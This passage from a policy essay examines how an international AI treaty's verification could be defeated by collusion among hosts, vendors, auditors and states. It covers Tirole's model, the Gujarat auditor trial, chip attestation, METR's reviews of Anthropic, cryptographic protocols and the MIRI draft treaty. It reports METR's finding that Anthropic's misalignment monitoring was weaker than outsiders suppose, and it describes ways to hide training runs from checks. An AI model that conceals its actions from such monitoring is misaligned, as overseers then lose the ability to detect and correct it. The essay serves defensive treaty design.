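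Equipment makers may have even more to lose than auditors. A chip maker could earn far more from selling chips to a host than from certifying what those chips do, so it might lose its largest customer by reporting a violation.

### Tirole's three-level model

The economist Jean Tirole analysed this kind of collusion in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his three-level model, a principal wants work done but cannot monitor it, an agent does the work, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. Sometimes the supervisor obtains proof that the agent's job is easier than the agent admits. The supervisor cannot forge such proof but can hide it by claiming to have learned nothing. The agent will pay for that silence, because the proof would let the principal demand more work for the same money.

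In Tirole's solution, the principal pays the supervisor at least as much for honest reporting as the agent would pay for silence, so the supervisor and agent gain nothing from a secret deal. Because this costs money, a supervisor who might collude is less useful to the principal than an honest one.

In an AI treaty, the principal is the group of states relying on the check, the supervisor is the vendor and the agent is the host. A simplified version of the model needs five quantities. Let *G* be the host's gain from concealing a violation, *R* the vendor's reward for reporting it, *p* the chance that someone later exposes the vendor's silence, *P* the penalty if that happens, and *F* the future profit that the vendor would lose by angering the host. Silence then costs the vendor, on average,

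*L* = *R* + *pP* − *F*.

A hidden deal is possible whenever *G* is greater than *L*. If *L* is negative, the vendor prefers silence even if the host offers nothing.

Suppose a forbidden training run is worth $50 million to the host. The vendor makes $4 million a year from the contract and expects to keep it for five more years, so *F* is $20 million. Exposure would cost the vendor $100 million in fines and lost clients, but its probability is only 10%. With no reward for reporting, *L* is 0 + 10 − 20, or minus $10 million. The table shows how *L* changes as the treaty improves the vendor's incentives.

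| Arrangement ($ millions) | *F* | *R* | *pP* | *L* | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host chooses the vendor, 10% chance of exposure | 20 | 0 | 10 | −10 | Yes, without a bribe |
| Treaty body assigns the vendor at random | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | Yes, for a bribe above 10 |
| Random assignment, and re-checks raise the chance of exposure to 30% | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | Yes, for a bribe above 30 |
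| The same, with a reward of 25 for reporting | 0 | 25 | 30 | 55 | No |

Renewal is a cheap way for the host to buy silence because it would have to pay some vendor for the work anyway. Under random assignment, the host can't offer renewal and has to offer an outright bribe, which is riskier and usually wasteful. If the host had to spend $2 for every $1 that reached the vendor, its $50 million gain would cover a bribe worth only $25 million to the vendor, and the third arrangement would already be enough to prevent a deal.

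Tirole assumes that the agent and supervisor can rely on each other to keep their bargain, although no court would enforce it. A renewable contract makes this assumption more realistic, since either side can punish the other next year. Random assignment ends the relationship before trust can develop. A treaty could also add contracts that reward either side for betraying the other.

Tirole's model is too optimistic when applied to AI because its supervisor can only hide evidence, whereas a vendor that signs attestations could also fabricate evidence of compliance. Fines may also fail to deter collusion. A government hiding a military AI model might value concealment at billions of dollars, so it could offer a vendor a bribe larger than any fine, which cannot take more than the vendor owns. It can also threaten a firm on its own territory. For violations that large, private vendors are probably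 useful only if another layer of verification is held by a party that the host cannot buy or threaten, such as a rival state.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on these incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of 473 industrial plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. Under the usual system, each plant chose and directly paid a private auditor, who measured the plant's air and water pollution for a report to the regulator.

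The economists put about half of the plants under a new system with four changes:

- The trial assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid them a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians re-measured a random sample of the readings soon after the auditors' visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The usual system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the technicians' measurements showed that 59% did. The false readings tended to fall just under the limit, as one would expect from auditors who knew what reading the plant needed. Across pollutants, 29% of readings under the usual system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%, which implies a rate of roughly 6%.

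Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the plants in the new one. Replacing bad auditors with good ones therefore cannot explain the whole improvement. The plants in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This modest reduction came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from a regulator that could close them down.

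The trial introduced the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. In the simplified model, random assignment and central payment reduce *F*, re-checks raise *p*, and pay for accuracy raises *R*. A treaty that copied only the random assignment might get much less than the 80% improvement, and perhaps very little if auditors no longer feared losing customers but still had no reason to work carefully.

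Gujarat was also a favourable place to test the idea. The regulator wanted accurate readings, and no single plant could intimidate it. Technicians could check a reading by returning to the chimney and measuring the same pollutant with a standard instrument. An AI auditor may have to judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, which can't be measured as clearly. Paying auditors for accuracy would therefore work better for chip counts and power readings than for judgements about danger.

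### Where an AI treaty would depend on vendors

Private firms would be involved in most of the technical layers. The chip maker is the hardest to replace, because Baker and colleagues base their on-chip layer on two security features whose usual versions depend on it. One is secure boot, which prevents a chip from running system software that its maker has not approved. The other is Confidential Computing, which protects data while the chip works on it and can produce signed evidence about the software in use. A typical check has four steps:

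1. The chip maker builds a public key into each chip and keeps the matching private key secret.
2. When the chip starts, it uses the public key to confirm that the maker has signed the system software. Otherwise it refuses to run it.
3. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key of its own.
4. The checker compares the fingerprint with a list of approved ones and uses the maker's certificate to confirm that the chip is genuine.

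The maker usually supplies the signature, the list and the certificate. If it approved software that left certain jobs out of the chip's records, the check would still succeed, because the chip would correctly report that it was running approved software. The signature shows who approved the software, but someone other than the maker would have to read its code to find out whether it records every job, and then confirm that the chip is running that same code.

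The maker could introduce such a change in a routine update years after the treaty's inspectors had examined the chips. Its own government could also order it to do so. This matters especially if the chips come from the state under inspection, or from a company that needs that state's permission to export.

| Vendor | How it could help to hide a violation | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Approve system software that omits some work from the record | A network tap or power meter from another supplier |
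| Maker of network taps | Leave some connections between chips unsampled | Inspection of the device by both sides |
| Supplier of power meters | Calibrate them to read low | The electricity company's own readings |
| Safety evaluator | Choose easy tests, or accept a weaker model than the one in use | A second evaluator with access to the same model |

Baker and colleagues propose ways to reduce the need to trust the chip maker. Independent experts could vet open designs for the security features, then scan finished chips to see whether the layout matches the design. Both sides could also physically guard the small clusters of computers that analyse the results.

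A treaty could also require two rival states to approve each version of the system software. That would stop the maker from quietly helping one of them. But it would let either state delay an urgent security fix, and if both wanted the same exemption from the rules, they could approve software that allowed it. States outside the arrangement would therefore also need the right to read the code.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

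Safety evaluation already has an example of a host choosing its auditor. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has repeatedly invited METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, to review its reports on the risks from its models. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also listed independence as a requirement, which rules out evaluators that own shares in the company. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

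METR had criticised Anthropic before gaining this access. In May 2026, it reviewed the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). The reviewers accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, but wrote that Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate and that they would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. They also found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

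The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

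The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But they thought the company's report fell far short of what was needed to rule out misalignment with confidence. They also told readers that some examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

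METR had much wider access for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, did about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, test scores and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

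Anthropic kept control over much of what the public could see. METR acknowledges in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR used its right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table describing in general terms what it could and could not discuss.

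Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety research and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped this check midway through the study, before METR had reached a conclusion. The company may have had a good reason, but a treaty auditor should not lose part of an audit because the host changed its mind.

METR still published an unwelcome comparison. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of its report called it "plausible" that the speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"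 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, and added that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This is good evidence that an auditor chosen by the host can remain independent, but weaker evidence about what would happen if METR found something that Anthropic badly wanted to hide. Anthropic's chief executive had already warned publicly in September that AI was increasingly building its own successors, so the main finding supported his position. A secret breach of a treaty would strain the relationship much more.

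### Access as a form of payment

METR took no money from Anthropic for the study, though the company supplied free use of its models. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, so it does not need audit fees to survive. This gives it some of the financial independence that central payment gave the auditors in Gujarat. But it still needs access to companies' unreleased models and internal data, and the companies decide whether to provide it. For METR, *F* in the simplified model is therefore the value of future access.

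METR is unusually open about this pressure. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the final publication, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. However, until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. METR said it allowed this partly because it depends on good relations with companies. It also admitted to setting "a relatively high bar for what redactions we pushed back on", and to leaving out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor very relevant.

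These compromises are reasonable for a voluntary trial, which might not have taken place without them. They would be dangerous in a treaty, because a host about to be caught could leave the process and the other parties might never learn that it was being examined.

The prospect of a job can create the same dependence. According to Bot Mutiny, one member of METR's team on the acceleration study had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. This seems to have done no harm, but few people have the skills to audit a leading AI company, and many of their potential employers are AI companies. A treaty could require a waiting period before auditors can join a company they have audited.

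Publishing more evidence would make auditors easier to judge. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that open evidence lets outside scientists see which evaluators are competent and makes it harder for companies to hire overly friendly ones. Cotra also accepts that commercial secrets make some redactions unavoidable. Rival governments would care even more than scientists do about judging the auditors. A Chinese official reading METR's conclusions about an American company would have to trust an American nonprofit's judgement about evidence the company had redacted.

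Legal powers could override some of the host's control. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanks Anthropic for allowing the study but supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the rest of the information. A subpoena might inform American legislators, but it would do little for a foreign government unless Congress chose to share what it learned.

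### Assigning and paying AI auditors

A treaty body could adapt the Gujarat system by approving a pool of auditors, drawing one at random for each audit and paying that auditor from a common fund. Suppose a host has influence over three of ten approved auditors. If the host chooses, it will pick one of those three every time, whereas a random draw will select one of them 30% of the time. If the treaty body draws two different auditors and each can report independently, the chance that both are under the host's influence is 3/10 × 2/9, or about 7%. With three auditors, the chance is less than 1%.

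Hosts will object that an unfamiliar auditor might steal a model or pass secrets to a competitor. This is a serious concern, especially if the auditor comes from a rival country, so the treaty would probably have to let hosts reject some auditors. But vetoes would also help hosts get friendly ones. In the example, striking two unfriendly auditors from the list would raise a host's chance of drawing a friendly one from 30% to 37.5% (3/8), and striking seven would make it certain. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar problem because governments may object to individual inspectors. In September 2023, Iran used this right to exclude several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. A small, fixed number of vetoes, all made public, seems a tolerable compromise.

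A treaty body that pays the auditors should also control their access and the redactions to their reports. The treaty could fix the scope of each audit in advance and require the auditor to tell every party if the host refuses to cooperate. A panel that has read the full report could rule on disputed redactions, so that a host could protect a trade secret without hiding a violation. The treaty body could also send a second auditor to repeat a random share of the tests before the host has time to change the model.

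Random assignment would work less well for chips, because only a few companies make advanced AI chips and a host will already have bought hundreds of thousands of them before the treaty begins. Paying the chipmaker centrally for its attestation work would also make little difference while the host remained a major customer. Buying the power meters and network taps from other suppliers and randomly assigning the people who inspect them would be more useful.

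The common fund needs protection too. If two governments provided most of its money and could withhold it, the body that assigns the auditors would have the same reason not to offend them that the auditors had under the old system. Fixed contributions paid several years in advance would help, particularly if no government could reduce its share after an unfavourable audit.

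## Cryptographic checks that assume some verifier is honest

Drawing auditors at random helps only if enough of them are honest. Cryptographers make the same kind of assumption about the people who run their protocols, but they have to state it, because any security proof depends on how many participants might cheat. Several recent protocols check AI computations for customers who do not trust the company running them, and an AI treaty could use the same methods.

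### Splitting a key among several states

A threshold scheme divides a power, often a secret key, among *n* holders so that any *t* of them can use it together but fewer cannot. In a method Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each holder receives a different point on the curve.

When *t* is 2, the curve is a straight line. If the line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*, the key is 7 and three holders might receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can work out the line and find the key. One holder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can cross the *y*-axis anywhere. Real systems use the same idea with very large numbers.

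In a treaty, five states (*n* = 5) might share the key to encrypted readings from a data centre, so that any *t* of them can decrypt the readings together. Any *t* states could therefore collude to read the host's secrets without telling anyone, and if *n* − *t* + 1 states refuse to cooperate, nobody can read the evidence.

| Shares needed to open the readings | States that could open them secretly | States that could keep them closed |
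|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

A high threshold protects the host's secrets but makes it easier to hide a violation. If the treaty requires four shares, two rivals that both want to hide something can do so by withholding theirs, provided that leaves fewer than four. The mathematics doesn't prevent this, because its guarantees hold only when the colluding group is below a certain size.

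### Checking a computation by repeating it

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) checks the answers of a language model that runs on strangers' computers. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's answers to encrypted requests. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a company trained a model as it promised. In all three systems, the provider (whoever does the work) posts a short fingerprint of its results on a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter. Verifiers then repeat some of the work, and the provider loses a deposit if they find it cheated.

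| System | What the verifiers repeat | Who has to be honest |
|---|---|---|
| VeriLLM | A model's answers | Most of the whole pool of verifiers |
| OVIG | Randomly chosen stretches of training | Most of the committee |
| EigenAI | Answers that somebody disputes | Verifiers with at least two-thirds of the money at stake |

Wang and colleagues first described VeriLLM as secure with only one honest verifier. Their current version assumes that most verifiers in the whole pool are honest, though a single honest verifier still has an important power. Checking is fast because a verifier already has the full answer and can process all its words at once, whereas the provider had to produce them one at a time. In a test on a fairly small model, verification added 0.78% to the computing time.

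A verifier might save even that effort by approving everything. To prevent this, VeriLLM makes each verifier post a fingerprint of its own intermediate results, then collects a random sample of those results and compares it with the provider's. This catches a lazy verifier but may not catch one working with the provider, because the two can agree on the same false numbers beforehand.

An honest verifier can then submit a zero-knowledge proof that the provider's result is wrong. Anyone can check this proof without seeing the private data behind it, and the system accepts it even if the other verifiers disagree. The table shows how much this could help if the system draws five verifiers from a pool of 100.

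| Dishonest verifiers in the pool | Chance that most of the five are dishonest | Chance that all five are dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15.8% | 0.2% |
| 60 | 68.6% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

The middle column gives the risk that a committee deciding by majority approves a false result. If one honest verifier can prove the error, the risk falls to the figure in the last column. But choosing the committee at random doesn't help when everyone in the pool has the same reason to cheat.

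VeriLLM also lets a provider appeal a rejection to a larger committee. With 30 dishonest verifiers in the pool, a committee of 15 has a dishonest majority only 3.7% of the time. Appeals protect an honest provider from a hostile committee, but they don't help when a friendly committee approves a false result, because the provider then has no reason to appeal. A treaty would need to let states that took no part in the check appeal the result.

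### Deposits and colluding committees

OVIG deals with training, which is closer to what an AI treaty would limit. The customer publishes the starting model, the data and the training procedure. The provider saves copies of the model at regular intervals and posts their fingerprints. The committee then repeats some of the intervals, which are drawn at random only after the fingerprints are posted.

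Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so two honest runs never match exactly. The committee therefore compares gradients, the values used to adjust the model during training, and accepts differences no larger than those between honest runs. None of the attacks that Su and colleagues tried got past this check, which added 14.3% to the computing required.

They explicitly exclude a corrupt majority on the committee, and their formula for the provider's deposit shows why they have to. Let *S* be what the provider saves by cheating, *V* its other gains from cheating successfully, *R* its fee, *p* the chance that the committee catches it, and *f* the chance that the committee wrongly rejects honest work. Honesty pays if the provider stands to lose a deposit *D* such that

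*D* > (*S* + (1 − *p*)*V*)/(*p* − *f*) − *R*.

With *S* at $6 million, *V* at $20 million, *R* at $12 million, *p* at 50% and *f* at 0.5%, the deposit must exceed about $20 million. If the provider is a government that values a secret military model at $5 billion, the deposit must exceed about $5.05 billion. The formula works only while *p* is larger than *f*. If most of the committee colludes with the provider, *p* falls to zero and no deposit is large enough.

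EigenAI fixes the software and the type of chip so precisely that repeating a request gives exactly the same output, and 10,000 test runs produced no mismatches. One honest verifier is enough to detect a false answer, but the penalty depends on a committee vote. A coalition with two-thirds of the votes can approve a false answer over everyone else's objections, and a coalition with just over a third can get an honest provider fined.

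Alves and colleagues' last resort in this case is for the people whose money backs the system to abandon the corrupted record and continue with a version that punishes the colluders. The treaty equivalent would be for the other members to leave and form a new agreement, which would achieve little if the colluding states owned most of the world's AI chips.

If every verifier colluded, the fingerprints in all three systems would survive, so the provider could not later replace its false results with honest ones. The automatic penalties would fail. An outsider who wanted to prove the cheating would need the data behind the fingerprints:

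- With VeriLLM, the customer has the question and the answer, and could repeat the work with the same model.
- With OVIG, the task is public, but the provider keeps the saved copies of the model and would have to hand them over.
- With EigenAI, outsiders can check signatures and fingerprints but cannot read the encrypted requests. Only approved, isolated computers can do that, using a key that several holders share.

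OVIG requires publishing a model's data, which a state would be very unlikely to do for a military model. A treaty would therefore probably have to use something like EigenAI's private checking, which gives outsiders the least evidence.

### A customer who agrees not to look

A cryptocurrency exchange holds digital money for its customers. To show that it can repay them all, it publishes a cryptographic summary of their balances and the total. Customers check that the summary includes their own balances, and auditors check the total. Mohamed and Karame (2026), in *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities*, point out a different kind of collusion, in which the exchange makes a secret deal with a customer.

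An exchange might hold $90 million but owe its customers $100 million, including $10 million to Alice. Just before the audit, it records her balance as zero and promises that she can withdraw her money ahead of other customers if she agrees not to check the recorded balance. The published total of what the exchange owes falls to $90 million, so it looks solvent. Alice risks very little, because if she loses confidence in the exchange, she can still check her balance and complain that it cheated her.

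According to earlier work, an exchange would be caught doing this even if only perhaps 0.05% of customers checked. That is true if customers check independently and at random, but Alice's chance of checking is zero.

Mohamed and Karame would fix this by having customers sign every change to their balances. The exchange must publish a proof that it has the signatures, and auditors can verify the proof without seeing anyone's balance. To record a zero for Alice, the exchange would need her signature on a withdrawal, and she could then no longer claim to be a victim. The design depends on honest auditors, but anyone can act as one, so an outsider could repeat the check even if the official auditors were corrupt. Even with honest auditors, the exchange could still borrow money for the day of the audit to make its assets look larger.

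A treaty could use a similar register for AI chips, with each owner signing for every sale. But signatures deter Alice because she wants her money back, whereas a company that wanted to hide chips from inspectors would be willing to sign a false statement that it had sold them.

### Paying one conspirator to betray the other

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017) address collusion more directly in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*. In their example, a customer sends the same calculation to two cloud companies and compares the answers, but will not notice if both companies agree to skip the work and send the same false answer. The paper proposes contracts that run automatically on a blockchain and make such a deal unsafe for whoever suggests it.

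The numbers here are illustrative, but they meet the conditions in the paper. Each company earns a fee of 10 and spends 8 on the calculation. A trusted arbiter can repeat the calculation for 25. The contracts build on each other:

1. The customer requires a deposit of 40 from each company. If their answers differ, the arbiter finds out who cheated. The cheat loses its deposit, and the honest company receives its fee plus the 15 left after paying the arbiter.
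2. The companies respond with a secret side agreement. The one that proposes it, the leader, pays the other, the follower, a bribe of 4. Each also puts up 60, which it loses if it does not send the agreed false answer.
3. The customer offers immunity and a reward to the first company that reports a side agreement. The informer still sends the false answer publicly, so it keeps its 60, but privately gives the customer the correct one.

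| What happens | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 2 | 2 |
| Both cheat without a side agreement | 10 | 10 |
| Only the leader cheats, without a side agreement | −40 | 17 |
| Both cheat under the side agreement | 6 | 14 |
| The follower breaks the side agreement by answering honestly | 20 | −43 |
| Both cheat under the side agreement, but the follower informs the customer | −44 | 21 |

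Without a side agreement, a company that expects the other to cheat earns 17 by being honest and only 10 by cheating too. The side agreement changes the 17 to a loss of 43, so honesty no longer pays better. The customer's offer then lets the follower betray the leader without breaking the side agreement, and the follower earns 21 by doing so instead of 14 by colluding. A leader that foresees this expects to lose 44, so it never proposes the side agreement, and both companies do the work.

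The informer gains 21 after losing its deposit of 40, spending 8 on the correct answer, keeping the bribe of 4 and receiving 65 from the customer. The customer can afford this because it has collected 80 in deposits. After it also pays the arbiter, its net cost is 10, half what it would have paid two honest companies. To discourage false reports, an informer must also put up 25, which it loses if the arbiter finds no cheating.

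Dong and colleagues argue that another agreement would not help the companies, because once the arbiter steps in, a company's payment depends only on whether it cheated. This seems too optimistic, because the companies could agree to destroy both their side deposits of 60 whenever the customer calls the arbiter. The informer would then end up with 21 − 60 = −39, so silence would again be the better choice. If the customer offered a larger reward, the companies could respond by increasing their side deposits.

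### Whether the contracts would work on states

The scheme depends on an honest customer who is outside the conspiracy and can pay. Under a treaty, states that hold no verification layer could partly fill this role by paying into a reward fund, and they might also offer something more valuable than money, such as access to advanced chips. But if the two colluding states ran the body that received reports, an informer would be reporting to the conspirators.

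The reward for informing would also have to be very large. Dong and colleagues analyse a single job and leave repeated dealings for later work. In repeated dealings, a government that informed would give up the future benefits of mutual silence, like that over the test leaks, and might face retaliation from a rival that could easily guess who had informed.

Enforceable deposits would be harder to arrange. On a blockchain, a program holds the money and neither company can take it back. States could place money with a bank in a third country before the treaty began, which might work for sums they could accept losing. For the $5 billion military model, each state would have to deposit more than the model was worth to it, and a powerful state could still pressure the bank or its government.

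The arbiter's job is easy in the cloud example because the calculation has one right answer. A treaty could probably find an arbiter for declared training runs. If the host provided the model and data, the arbiter could repeat part of the run. A secret run leaves nothing to repeat, so the arbiter would have to judge satellite images, power readings and witness accounts. Governments could dispute that evidence, as they did with the Vela flash.

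The contracts would probably work better on companies than on governments. A treaty body could hold a meaningful deposit from a firm that makes network taps, and a reward of $50 million might persuade the firm to report a bribe. The same reward would be much less likely to persuade a government to expose a violation it was also committing.

### Proofs that anyone can check

If only one government has seen a spy's report or a power reading, other states can use it only if that government discloses it. Anyone can check a zero-knowledge proof, so its value does not depend on a particular government's willingness to disclose what it knows. A treaty could require hosts to publish such proofs by a fixed date and treat a missing proof as a violation. Every member would then notice if a host failed to publish one, so two rivals could not hide the failure by staying silent.

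This currently takes too much computation to be practical for large models. Dong and colleagues put the usual overhead of cryptographic proofs at a thousand to a billion times the original computation. Methods have improved since 2017, but Alves and colleagues estimate that proving one full pass through a large language model still takes minutes to hours. Training involves an enormous number of passes. Proofs about smaller matters, such as whether a register of chips adds up, are already practical.

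Even an efficient proof would cover only the computation it describes. A host could publish valid proofs for all its declared work while running a hidden cluster elsewhere. Similarly, a proof can show that power readings add up to the declared total, but not that the meter was accurate. Finding undeclared activity would still depend on inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers, and therefore on someone being willing to disclose what they found.

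Fingerprints could at least make that evidence harder to destroy. Each layer-holder could post a daily fingerprint of its raw readings without revealing anything about them. A government that kept quiet about a violation could not pass off altered records as the originals ten years later, unless it had falsified them before posting that day's fingerprint. A later government, or an employee with a copy, could use the fingerprint to prove what the readings had shown.

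## Proposed AI agreements led by the United States and China

Cryptography can protect evidence, but governments would still have to agree on who runs the checks and who reads the results. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers expect that superintelligent AI built with current methods would lead to human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

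No government has tried such a treaty, so any forecast of which parties would expose others' cheating is hypothetical. The wording of the draft and the recent conduct of the two governments offer some evidence for such a forecast.

### Who holds the layers in the MIRI draft

An Executive Council governs the treaty. Its only initial members are the United States and China, and both must agree to every new decision. A Coalition Technical Body handles daily work: it registers chips, sets standards and collects reports. The Council's members pay for this body and choose its Director-General, and either member can veto the body's decisions.

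The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 required. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. A French university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would therefore need consent from both Washington and Beijing.

Chip tracking depends more on each government's own efforts. Within 120 days, every member must find all clusters on its territory that are more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (together worth about $500,000 in 2025), move them to declared sites and register them. Other members can check this through inspections and records. The Technical Body also coordinates monitoring of new chips from factory to installation.

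The Technical Body would have to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China. No other member would have that right, although the Council could show sensitive information to states it invites to its discussions. American and Chinese officials would interview AI researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

Any member can question another's conduct and expect an explanation within five days. It can also request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. But the Council must approve the visit by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a Council member whose own site is under suspicion. Read literally, the draft would let the United States block an inspection in Nevada even if China and every other member wanted one. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention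 an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

The veto is a serious flaw because it protects a Council member even from a hostile rival. China could still publish its own intelligence about the Nevada site but could not send inspectors to confirm it.

Other members have some ways around the Council. Employees can report violations to any member, which must protect them from retaliation and offer them asylum. A member with credible evidence can respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, force. The Director-General may also publish details from reviews of AI models if this might reduce the risk of human extinction, though the Council can dismiss the Director-General if both its members agree. Most of these provisions help states that already have evidence, but few states have intelligence services that could find a secret data centre in America or China.

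Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that no agreement would work without the two leading AI powers and that fewer decision-makers can act faster. They also expect that the Council might admit other powerful states. Both arguments are good reasons to give the United States and China a large say in decisions, but weaker reasons to limit who sees the findings, since twenty more governments could read an inspection report without delaying anything. The risk that one of those governments might leak the report is a better argument for secrecy.

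### Two less detailed designs

Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution should oversee verification. They propose a neutral data centre, probably in a third country, where one state could prove that its computing followed the rules without showing its data to the other. Both states would inspect the building, and nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. The host country would gain little power and would have no automatic right to see the results.

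In a footnote, they suggest a more useful role for third parties. A data centre could have three recording devices, one from each rival and one from a credible outsider, which would alert everyone if their records differed. This could reveal tampering with one device, but it would not reveal a forbidden run that all three had recorded correctly unless the outsider could also read the records.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a more modest bargain in which the United States and China would warn each other about large training runs without capping them. National laws would require AI companies and cloud providers to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat that both governments controlled would compare the records with chip inventories and request access if something looked wrong. Daley limits the example to two states for simplicity, and accepts that a real scheme would need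 help from other states that host chips.

| Question | Scher and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Daley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tracks chips? | Each government, with checks by other members | Both sides inspect the hardware; no single tracker | Companies keep records, which a joint secretariat checks |
| Who inspects? | Mainly American and Chinese officials and the Technical Body | The state doing the checking, or an institution acting for it | The joint secretariat |
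| Who sees the findings? | The United States and China see everything | The two sides to each check | The secretariat and, presumably, both governments |
| What can other members demand? | Explanations, and inspections if the Council agrees | Left open | Left open |

States have less reason to cheat on a warning scheme because they can train whatever they like if they declare the run. But Daley points out that a state expecting a lasting advantage from being first would not want to warn its rival.

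### What the two governments have agreed so far

Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about AI but have not accepted any checks. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue planned for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House called the planned talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it lets each government decide what to report.

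*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Donald Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and cited the Department of Justice as the main guardrail, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge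 of military AI*, 2026).

The table sets a forecast for four kinds of violation beside the closest evidence.

| Violation | Would the rival expose it? (scenario) | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Secret frontier training run | Probably, if exposure could stop it | The Krasnoyarsk radar, but also American silence about Iraq before 1990 |
| Abuse of military exemptions | Uncertain | Lighter checks for sensitive sites in the MIRI draft |
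| Lax treatment of domestic companies | Probably not | Mutual silence about nuclear test leaks |
| Limits enforced only on other states | No | The unequal duties in the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

### A secret frontier training run

A secret training run is the violation a rival would most want to expose, and it is fairly hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre equivalent to 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one equivalent to 1,000. By their estimates, 1,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days. A run a hundred times larger would take the same chips more than three years, or 10,000 chips about four months. The most threatening runs therefore need clusters that a rival has a good chance of finding, unless better algorithms reduce the computation required.

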